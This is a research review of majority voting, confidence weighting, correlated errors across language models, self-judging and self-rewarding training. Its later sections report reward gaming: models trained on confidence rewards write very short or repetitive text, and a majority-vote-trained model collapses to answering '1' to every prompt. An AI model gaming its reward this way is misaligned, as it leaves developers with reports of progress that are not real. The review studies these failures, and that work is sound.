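Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confident samples are right more often and the weights differ enough to outweigh the majority. If six samples of the car question give 45 and two give 40, the two correct samples need an average weight more than three times that of the others. If all eight give 45, no weighting can change the result.

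Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes with eight models on five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, answer length and the number of hedging words, and one method combined six signals. None of the combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, five passed the usual 5% significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

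The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time, so weighting changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. These tests counted all eight samples in the vote, so they don't show whether discarding low-confidence samples first would help.

In the method that combined six signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer counted as evidence of correctness with reasoning off, but as evidence of error with reasoning on. Althoubi argues that the reasoning largely determines the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability measures how strongly the reasoning favors that answer, which may be wrong. At 32 billion parameters, turning reasoning on changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

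Asking a model to state its confidence has not worked reliably either. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer yes-or-no questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Compared with a plain vote, weighting votes by confidence raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of factual questions, from 80% to 84%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 77% to 74%. With only 100 questions, neither change is distinguishable from chance.

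### Whether other models repeat the mistake

A second model might catch an error that the first one always makes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This suggests that self-consistent errors are mostly specific to individual models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions and 349 models on about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% in the first set and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

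More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for the four-option set, two models of average accuracy would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both missed, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate would do so on about 74%. Models from the same company or built on the same architecture also agreed more often. Some pairs almost always agreed, such as Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between these two models.

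Random choice is a weak baseline because wrong options are rarely equally likely to be picked. A test writer may include one that matches a common misconception, and two models with nothing else in common could both pick it. Faulty answer keys also inflate the figures, because two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. This matters most for accurate models, since faulty keys account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

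Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 25 answers from each of their five models, which had 4 to 235 billion parameters, giving 125 votes per question. They tried five ways of combining the votes on four sets of yes-or-no questions, and none gave a consistent gain over a single sample. Three of the sets had 100 questions each and the fourth had 35, too few to detect small gains. On BoolQ, combining 25 votes from gpt-oss-20b alone raised its accuracy from 74% to 80%, but doing the same with each of the other four models barely changed the accuracy of three of them.

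On a yes-or-no question, a vote over many samples helps only if the model is right more than half the time, because every wrong answer is the same. Such questions also cannot show whether two models make the same mistake for the same reason, because two wrong models always agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nevertheless describe yes-or-no questions as the most favourable setting for this kind of polling. Their results on MATH, where a wrong answer can take many values, are better evidence of shared mistakes. When several of the models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

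| Source | Questions included | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | one model always gives the same wrong answer | the other model always gives it too | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, four options | both models are wrong | both choose the same option | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, mostly ten options | both models are wrong | both choose the same option | 42% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, MATH | several models are wrong | they converge on one wrong answer | 53% |

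These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose one model makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and a second model answers 60 of them correctly. On the other 40, the second model gives the first model's wrong answer 24 times, including 10 where it does so in every sample. The overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure (10 of 100), while the models agree on 60% of the questions both get wrong by Kim and colleagues' measure (24 of 40). The second model disagrees with the first on 76 of the 100 questions.

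### Two models accepting the same false claim

When one model checks another, the important quantity is how often both accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this rate into two parts. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

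p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both models have an error rate of 20% and the correlation is 0.36, they share an error on 9.8% of false claims. That share falls to 8.2% if the correlation drops to 0.26, or to 6.8% if the correlation stays at 0.36 and both error rates drop to 15%.

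Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used probes to read each model's judgment of the same fixed claims from its hidden state. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the families contributed only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which raised the rate of shared errors in cross-family pairs. Without those two families, shared errors with the second type of probe were equally common within and across families.

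Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted in their written output was false, and the check could certify only 2% to 11%.

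They also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. Using both models' hidden states worked no better than using those of the better single model. Probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did better, with an AUROC of 0.90. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a larger second model helped most.

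### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often a whole group of models fails together, which correlations between pairs do not show. The group contained 67 models from 21 providers, including commercial models current in June 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If all the models are wrong together on a share β of the questions, a system that picks one of their answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time. This limit applies to voting and to routers, which choose a model for each question.

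Pairwise correlations cannot determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. If either zero or two models are wrong on each question, with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three never fail together. If either one or three are wrong, again with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three fail together on a quarter of questions. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both cases.

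Chen's explanation for failures across a whole pool is that some questions are hard for every model. Suppose this is true of a share h of the questions, and that on the rest each of m models errs independently with probability q. Then

β = h + (1 − h)q^m.

With h at 5% and q at 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions. Ten models all fail on 5.0%, and adding more barely lowers that rate because only the second term shrinks.

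All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 5, or 7.9%.

The 5.2% may overstate real mathematical failure. Chen's best model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, while Qwen3-8B averaged 94.8% in Althoubi's test with reasoning on. Differences in settings or grading may therefore explain why every model seemed to miss some of the questions.

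Whether every model misses a question also depends on the question's format. At least one of the 52 models that Chen included answered each GPQA-Diamond question correctly, but with four options, some models would guess right even if none knew the answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model missed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). At least one model answered each of those 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so grading errors may have affected the result.

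Models that all get a question wrong may not choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of the models it studied got wrong. On these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choices would give, to 100%, where every model chose the same wrong answer.

At least one model in a group often has the right answer, but a vote may not select it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of them. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

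In Manrique and colleagues' test of 15 models, the majority vote scored almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6%. It scored below the best model, partly because weaker models had equal votes. Their conclusion that majority voting does not help therefore depends on comparing the vote with the best model. Chen found a similar effect on MMLU-Pro, where a vote among three models of mixed ability scored on average ten points below the best of them. When the models had similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points in one set of tests.

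### What causes the repetition

Some repeated errors come from the questions themselves. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian legal questions. One referred to a document that was not in the prompt, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a disputed legal doctrine. For the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a specific answer instead.

A model may also favour an option because of its place in the list. In a test by Ding, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the same options appeared in a different order. This bias can make one model give the same answer repeatedly, and it can make different models agree if they favour the same position.

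Althoubi argues that position bias cannot explain why reasoning concentrates errors, because the weights and the options are the same with and without reasoning. That argument is incomplete, since the chain of reasoning changes the text just before the answer and could strengthen or weaken the bias. The increase in error concentration on MATH-500, AIME and AMC is better evidence, because those problems have no options to order.

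The position of information in a long prompt has a clearer effect. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (2026), Byerly and Khashabi gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They placed that document at the beginning, middle or end and drew eight samples each time. When the models had to identify the right document among 30 and it came at the end, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. The question was the same wherever the document appeared, so the document's position caused the extra errors.

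Combining the eight samples did not remove the bias. For two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy at finding the document by 20 to 25 percentage points compared with a single greedy answer. The drop does not measure the effect of voting alone, because GPT-4o picked the final answer and the samples were generated at a higher temperature than the greedy answer.

Different models may also share an *inductive bias*, a tendency to respond in a certain way when the evidence does not settle the answer. To look for one, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so shared knowledge of the answer could not produce agreement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

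kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick A does not raise kappa. The highest kappa for a pair of models was 0.35. If both models used the four letters equally often, they would match on 51% of the strings, instead of the 25% expected by chance. The models must therefore have responded to some of the same features of the strings.

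Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to similar architectures and inductive biases, but the experiment cannot separate those from the effects of shared training data. Models trained on much of the same text could have learned the same response to a stray letter or symbol. The result shows that models can agree without sharing a belief about the answer, but not how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way.

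Shared training data is the most familiar explanation but has the least direct evidence. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training text or from biases introduced by later supervised training, but they tested neither idea. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. This fits both ideas but can't distinguish between them, because a company's models may share data, training methods and sometimes an earlier set of weights. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on text that contains a particular misconception and one on text without it, and compare how often each makes that mistake.

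## When a model judges its own answers

A judge scores each solution separately, regardless of how often its answer occurs, so it can select a correct answer that would lose a majority vote, but also a wrong answer that hardly ever occurs. Suppose a model answers the car question with 40, the correct average speed, in 95% of samples and with 45 in the other 5%. The judge scores every solution ending in 40 at 8.0 and every solution ending in 45 at 8.1, perhaps because the wrong solutions are shorter and read more smoothly. Best-of-n then returns 45 whenever at least one of the n samples contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^n. Its accuracy falls from 95% with one sample to 60% with ten and 0.6% with a hundred. A majority vote over ten samples would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

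More generally, as n grows, best-of-n increasingly returns the solutions that the judge rates highest. If the judge gives whole-number grades, many solutions may tie for the top grade, and accuracy approaches the share of them that are correct. Suppose all the wrong solutions above get the top grade but only half of the correct ones do. Best-of-n would then be right about 90% of the time, however large n is. The harm a judge does therefore depends on which solutions it rates highest, and its average accuracy can hide this.

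### Checking an answer without solving the problem again

The best argument for letting a model judge its own answers is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Dividing the 120 kilometres by an average speed of 45 kilometres per hour gives two hours and 40 minutes, but the trip took three hours, so 45 is wrong. A model that averages the two speeds when it solves the problem might still do this division correctly, so the check would not repeat the mistake.

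Huang, Block and colleagues make the argument more formally in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025). A language model can quickly compute the probability it assigns to a given text, but finding the text with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method is fast on every instance. A model can therefore contain information about good answers that it rarely uses when generating answers.

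*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested whether models use this advantage when they choose among their own answers. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, attempted 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions, then read all eight in a single prompt and picked the one most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared this choice with a majority vote over the same eight solutions, so only the selection method differed.

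| Model and benchmark | One sample | Model's choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The vote beat the model's choice by 5 to 17 percentage points for the two smaller models. The 7B model's gaps of 2.0 and 1.3 points could be due to chance. In most rows, the model's choice was little better than a single random sample, or slightly worse. The smallest model picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time, which is almost the same as drawing one sample. Asking for a separate score for each solution might have worked better.

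The gap narrowed at 7B mainly because the model overrode the majority less often, on 32 of 300 questions compared with 85 for the smallest model. Across all three models, either the vote or the model's choice was right, but not both, in 90 cases. The model's choice was right in only 11 of these. The 7B model accounted for 11 of the 90 cases and was right in 3, but 11 cases are too few to tell whether larger models are right more often when they override the vote. Training may matter more than size, since Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a judge trained for the task beat majority voting at about 7 billion parameters.

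Mirzaei also ran Reflexion, a method in which a model reviews its own answer and tries again if it finds a mistake. The smallest model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions and so never tried again, although about a quarter of its GSM8K answers and more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong.

### Voting over a judge's verdicts

Asking the same judge several times can average out random slips, but it can also reinforce a mistaken rule. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested this by giving models worked solutions to linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. A standard solution moves the x terms to one side, while a valid but roundabout one might first double both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then reach 4x = −24 and x = −6. The models had to decide whether the final answer was correct, whether every step was valid, and which step was the first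 wrong one. To judge the final answer, a model only needs to substitute −6 into the original equation.

GPT-OSS-20B judged the final answer correctly for 97.7% of 1,080 standard solutions, but for only 76.3% of 1,080 solutions with unusual steps. When Mazdarani and Toxtli took a majority vote over seven verdicts, the model's accuracy on the unusual solutions dropped to 32.0%. Two-thirds of the unusual solutions ended in the correct answer, half of those despite an invalid step, so a judge that always accepted the final answer would have scored 66.7%.

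Mazdarani and Toxtli attribute the drop to voting, which they say reinforces a rule the model consistently misapplies. But voting can't account for all of it, because they produced the single verdict with greedy decoding and the seven votes at a temperature of 0.3. When the vote is wrong, at most three of the seven verdicts can be right, so even if all seven were right whenever the vote was right, the individual verdicts could have averaged at most 61% accuracy. At least 15 of the 44 points therefore came from the change in sampling. Malformed replies counted as wrong, so formatting failures may also have contributed.

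The other two tasks gave contradictory results. On unusual solutions with no mistakes, the seven-way vote correctly found no wrong step in 95.8% of cases, up from 24.7% with a single verdict. But when the question was whether every step was valid, the vote was correct for only 18.6% of the same solutions. This can happen when three of the seven samples find no mistake and the other four each mark a different step as wrong. In the vote on location, those four are split, so "no wrong step" wins with three votes. In the yes-or-no vote, all four count as "invalid", which wins four to three.

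Voting worked much better for one judge after training. Mazdarani and Toxtli fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on solutions labelled by an exact-arithmetic program, which is an external signal. Voting then raised the model's accuracy at finding the first wrong step in the unusual solutions from 44.9% to 81.7%.

### Several judges with the same preference

A developer can also average the scores of several reward models, which together form an ensemble. Suppose judge j gives a solution the score

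q + b + eⱼ,

where q is the solution's quality, b is a preference that all the judges share, and eⱼ is noise that differs from judge to judge. Averaging k judges divides the variance of the noise by k but leaves b unchanged. Preferences that differ between judges can cancel out, but shared ones can't.

If judges share a preference for wrong answers, averaging their scores can make best-of-n worse. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are correct, and the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, but wrong answers score half a standard deviation higher on average. With one judge, best-of-n returns a wrong answer about 15% of the time, because there are many more correct answers and one of them usually gets the highest score by chance. Averaging 16 judges with independent noise cuts the spread to a quarter, so the wrong answers' average lead grows to two standard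 deviations and best-of-n returns one of them about 80% of the time.

Taking the lowest score instead of the average helps if at least one judge rates the wrong solutions poorly. That requires judges with different weaknesses, which can be hard to find. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the errors became less correlated, but both models still accepted nearly as many of the same false claims. Their test used true-or-false judgments, so the overlap between reward models' scores could differ.

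### Preference for a model's own work

Models may also share a preference for text like their own. A judge with this preference could do the most harm on work that people still do better than models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The tasks came from a collection, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), that includes graphic design and planning research projects. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

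Evidence on self-preference is mixed. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. But Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026) found that models judging stories only slightly favoured stories written by models from their own family.

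When a model chooses among its own samples, a general preference for its own work raises all their scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The model's preferences among its own answers do affect it, and training can then make the preferred answers more common.

### Training toward the likeliest response

Huang, Block and colleagues analyse this kind of training with a simple self-reward. For a response y to a prompt x, the reward is

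r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the whole response. Most self-judging systems ask for a written grade instead, but this reward makes it possible to prove results. By their definition, training succeeds if the new model gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the base model's most likely response, on all but a share ε of prompts. The definition doesn't mention correctness.

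They study two ways of reaching this goal. In one, the developer draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability, and fine-tunes the model on it. The other uses reinforcement learning to maximise the average self-reward minus β times a measure of distance from the base model. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to

π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, this squares each probability before rescaling. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that recomputes the reward from the current model in every round. If every round squared the probabilities, a response that started at 60%, with the only alternative at 40%, would rise to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds, whether or not it was correct.

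The most likely response may also differ from the most common final answer. A model might produce one stock solution ending in 45 with a probability of 10%, and fifty different solutions ending in 40 with a probability of 1% each. A vote would pick 40, but training toward the most likely response would favour 45.

When the model samples only from its original distribution, it can find its likeliest response only if that response turns up often enough. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*,

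C = average over prompts of 1/π(y* | x),

where y* is the most likely response. Unlike pass@k, this coefficient has nothing to do with whether a response is correct. If y* has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100, and y* appears about once in a hundred samples. They prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to drawing such samples and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. For long responses, C can be enormous, because even the most likely text may have a tiny probability.

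Online exploration can relax this condition. The partly trained model writes new responses, the algorithm looks up their probabilities under the base model, and a bonus rewards unfamiliar kinds of response, so training can reach texts that the base model would almost never have produced. The number of samples needed then depends on how much the probability of one response reveals about others, rather than on C. The proof also assumes that the most likely response is more probable than every other by some minimum ratio. Exploration makes the base model's most likely response easier to find but doesn't change whether that response is correct.

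Huang, Block and colleagues also tested whether likely responses tend to be correct. They drew 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and returned the most probable one. Accuracy was higher than with greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 model-task combinations and lower in 18. It rose on five of the six tasks for Mistral-7B and fell on four for GPT-3.5.

### Training on the model's own grades

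Yuan and colleagues had already tried self-judged training, using the model's written grades as the reward. They trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, in three rounds. The first round used human-written examples and model-written gradings that agreed with human rankings. The model rewarded itself only in the second and third rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
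| Response length, relative to round 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but GPT-4 chose the winners, and language models acting as judges often prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from later rounds. This supports the overall result but doesn't separate better content from greater length. The model also became a slightly better judge during self-rewarding, but most of its improvement came before that, when training on the gradings in the first round raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%.

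The evaluation didn't track individual mistakes across rounds, so it couldn't show whether the loop removed systematic errors. It found little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge its solutions step by step.

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) examined what repeated training improves when the labels are more reliable than a model's own grades. The researchers trained Mistral-7B for up to five rounds on its own samples, using reference answers to identify the correct ones. They collected the test problems that a later model solved but the first-round model had missed with greedy decoding. Given 64 samples per problem, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. The later rounds had therefore mostly increased the probability of correct answers the model could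 already produce. The evidence is weaker on CommonsenseQA, one of the four benchmarks, because its questions have only five options, so 64 samples may include a lucky guess.

Wu and colleagues also found that both correct and incorrect solutions became less varied. After training on GSM8K, the models' accuracy on the hardest algebra problems in MATH fell further behind their accuracy on the easiest. A model that relies on its own judgment must also recognise which answers are correct.

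In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate that judgment needs to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions for three rounds and treated GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. At the start, the model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Training with the model's own verdicts as rewards raised the share of answers that GPT-5 accepted from 89.9% to 92.2%. When some of the wrong verdicts were corrected, the share rose to 95.6% instead.

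Zhu and colleagues then reversed some of the correct verdicts at random. With initial agreement at 80.6%, three rounds of training brought almost no gain, and at 72.1% the share of accepted answers fell by 13.3 points. These thresholds apply to one model and one task, and they shifted with a smaller model. Because the added errors were random, a judge with a consistent bias might have a different threshold.

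Most of the damage at 72.1% came from the judge changing along with the model. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a fixed judge, starting from the same first update. Over the next two rounds, the share of accepted answers fell by 0.1 points with the fixed judge and by 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself.

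## Training a model on its own majority answer

When a model judges its own answers, training changes both its answers and its judgments. Training also affects the labels in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because each label is the most common answer among 64 samples from the current model. TTRL repeats this vote each time training returns to a question. Zuo and colleagues trained models this way on the test questions themselves, using 32 of the 64 samples for each GRPO update.

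The models attempted each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 ten times and each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 eighty times. The table gives single-sample accuracy, in percent, before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
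| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics were large. On MATH-500, the 7B model did almost as well as when it trained on the true answers to the same problems. Training on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so it had not merely memorised its own answers. On GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions, the gains were small or absent.

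Part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish solutions properly. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, using 624 tokens on average. On the hardest problems, where finishing properly helps less, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

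### What one update does to a wrong majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens to a single question. They use the same kind of objective as Huang, Block and colleagues, average reward minus β times a distance, but measure the distance from the current model. A larger β means smaller changes. The exact solution multiplies the probability of every rewarded sample by e^(1/β), leaves the other samples alone, and rescales so that the total is one. If p is the probability of the majority answer, one round changes it to

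p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose a model answers the car question with 45, the wrong average speed, 60% of the time and with the correct 40 in 30% of samples. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72, and two rounds give:

| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (wrong majority) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 40 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

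The update shrinks the probability of every losing answer by the same factor, whether that answer is correct or a slip, so the correct answer stays three times as likely as all the other losing answers together.

A real training step moves only part of the way toward this solution. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if every later vote picks the same answer as the first and every update raises that answer's probability by at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. Without that minimum, the probability could rise at every step and still level off at 0.9. Each round then multiplies the other answers' total probability by a roughly constant factor, which is 0.37 for full steps with β = 1. The theorem holds whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

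To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. In every run, the answer that led at the start kept its lead, and its share of the samples grew from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. An answer can therefore become nearly certain without broad initial support, as long as it starts in the lead.

With fewer samples, the first assumption is less secure, because a small vote can pick a less likely answer by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling error from the error that occurs when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 60% of the time. A vote picks the wrong answer in 73% of cases with nine samples and in about 95% with 65. In this case, adding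 samples reduces the chance variation but also makes the correct answer less likely to be rewarded. Wang and colleagues propose a method that makes the model learn more cautiously from close votes. They do not try to correct cases where the most likely answer is wrong, which they consider generally impossible to identify without external supervision.

The distance penalty offers little protection either. In the derivation, each round measures distance from the current model, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting point over many rounds. A penalty that measured distance from the base model would stop the wrong answer's probability at 0.80 when β = 1. But in their experiments, He and colleagues set β to 0.005, and the penalty delayed the decline by only about 40 steps. At that value the multiplier is e^200, so the majority answer could take practically all the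 probability even if distance were measured from the base model.

On AMC, Zuo and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's single samples became over 20 points more accurate than its original vote over 16 samples. If the theorem described every question in the set, single-sample accuracy would have settled at the accuracy of that first vote, so some votes must have changed from wrong to right during training. This is possible because an update on one question can change the vote on another. With longer training, some votes also changed from right to wrong.

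### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, with eight samples per problem. One run used the model's majority answer to each problem as the label, and another used the true answer. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the model trained on majority answers at first matched or exceeded the one trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell, while the reward for agreeing with the majority kept rising.

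They also tracked the share of samples for which the majority vote gave the same reward as the answer key would have. This share fell along with test accuracy. It is zero for any problem where all the samples agree on a wrong answer, because each sample earns 1 when it should earn 0.

The training settings greatly affected when the model collapsed. With 32 samples per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, but with eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. He and colleagues also tried splitting each batch of problems into many small updates, so that most updates relied on votes from an older version of the model. In the most extreme case, the model collapsed within 20 steps. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

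A majority vote is one of several rewards a model can supply for itself. He et al. compared it with four others, each based on the model's confidence in its tokens, and tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | agreeing with the most common answer | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | next-token probabilities far from uniform | slow decline |
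| Probability | a high product of the token probabilities | very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | low average uncertainty about the next token | repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | a high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Ten tokens at 99% each score 0.90, and a hundred score 0.37. An average has no such length penalty, and a model can raise it by adding text that is easy to predict, such as a phrase it has just written.

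He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable with any reward of this kind. Their evidence is strongest for majority voting and less clear for self-certainty, which in some of the tuning runs neither collapsed nor improved the model much. Their convergence theorem also covers only majority voting, and they only sketch an extension to other rewards, which leaves out self-certainty.

Models differ in how soon they collapse. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a version of the Qwen model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions showed no collapse during the run. He and colleagues propose testing a base model by measuring the step at which the vote's rewards become almost entirely wrong. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on true answers. The test needs no answer key and used less than a fifth of the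 tokens of full training, though seven models from three families are a small basis for a general rule.

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes each. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, so these runs test confidence rather than voting. In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the greedy answer was right. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. The model already favoured a correct solution as a whole, but choosing the most likely token at each step led to a wrong answer.

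### One answer for every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw a more abrupt collapse in a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, using majority votes over 32 samples as the answers. When trained on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, the model did about as well on new competition questions as one trained on true answers. When trained on the harder DAPO problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then fell sharply, just as the agreement among its samples jumped. After 1,200 steps, it answered every prompt with a few incoherent tokens followed by the number 1.

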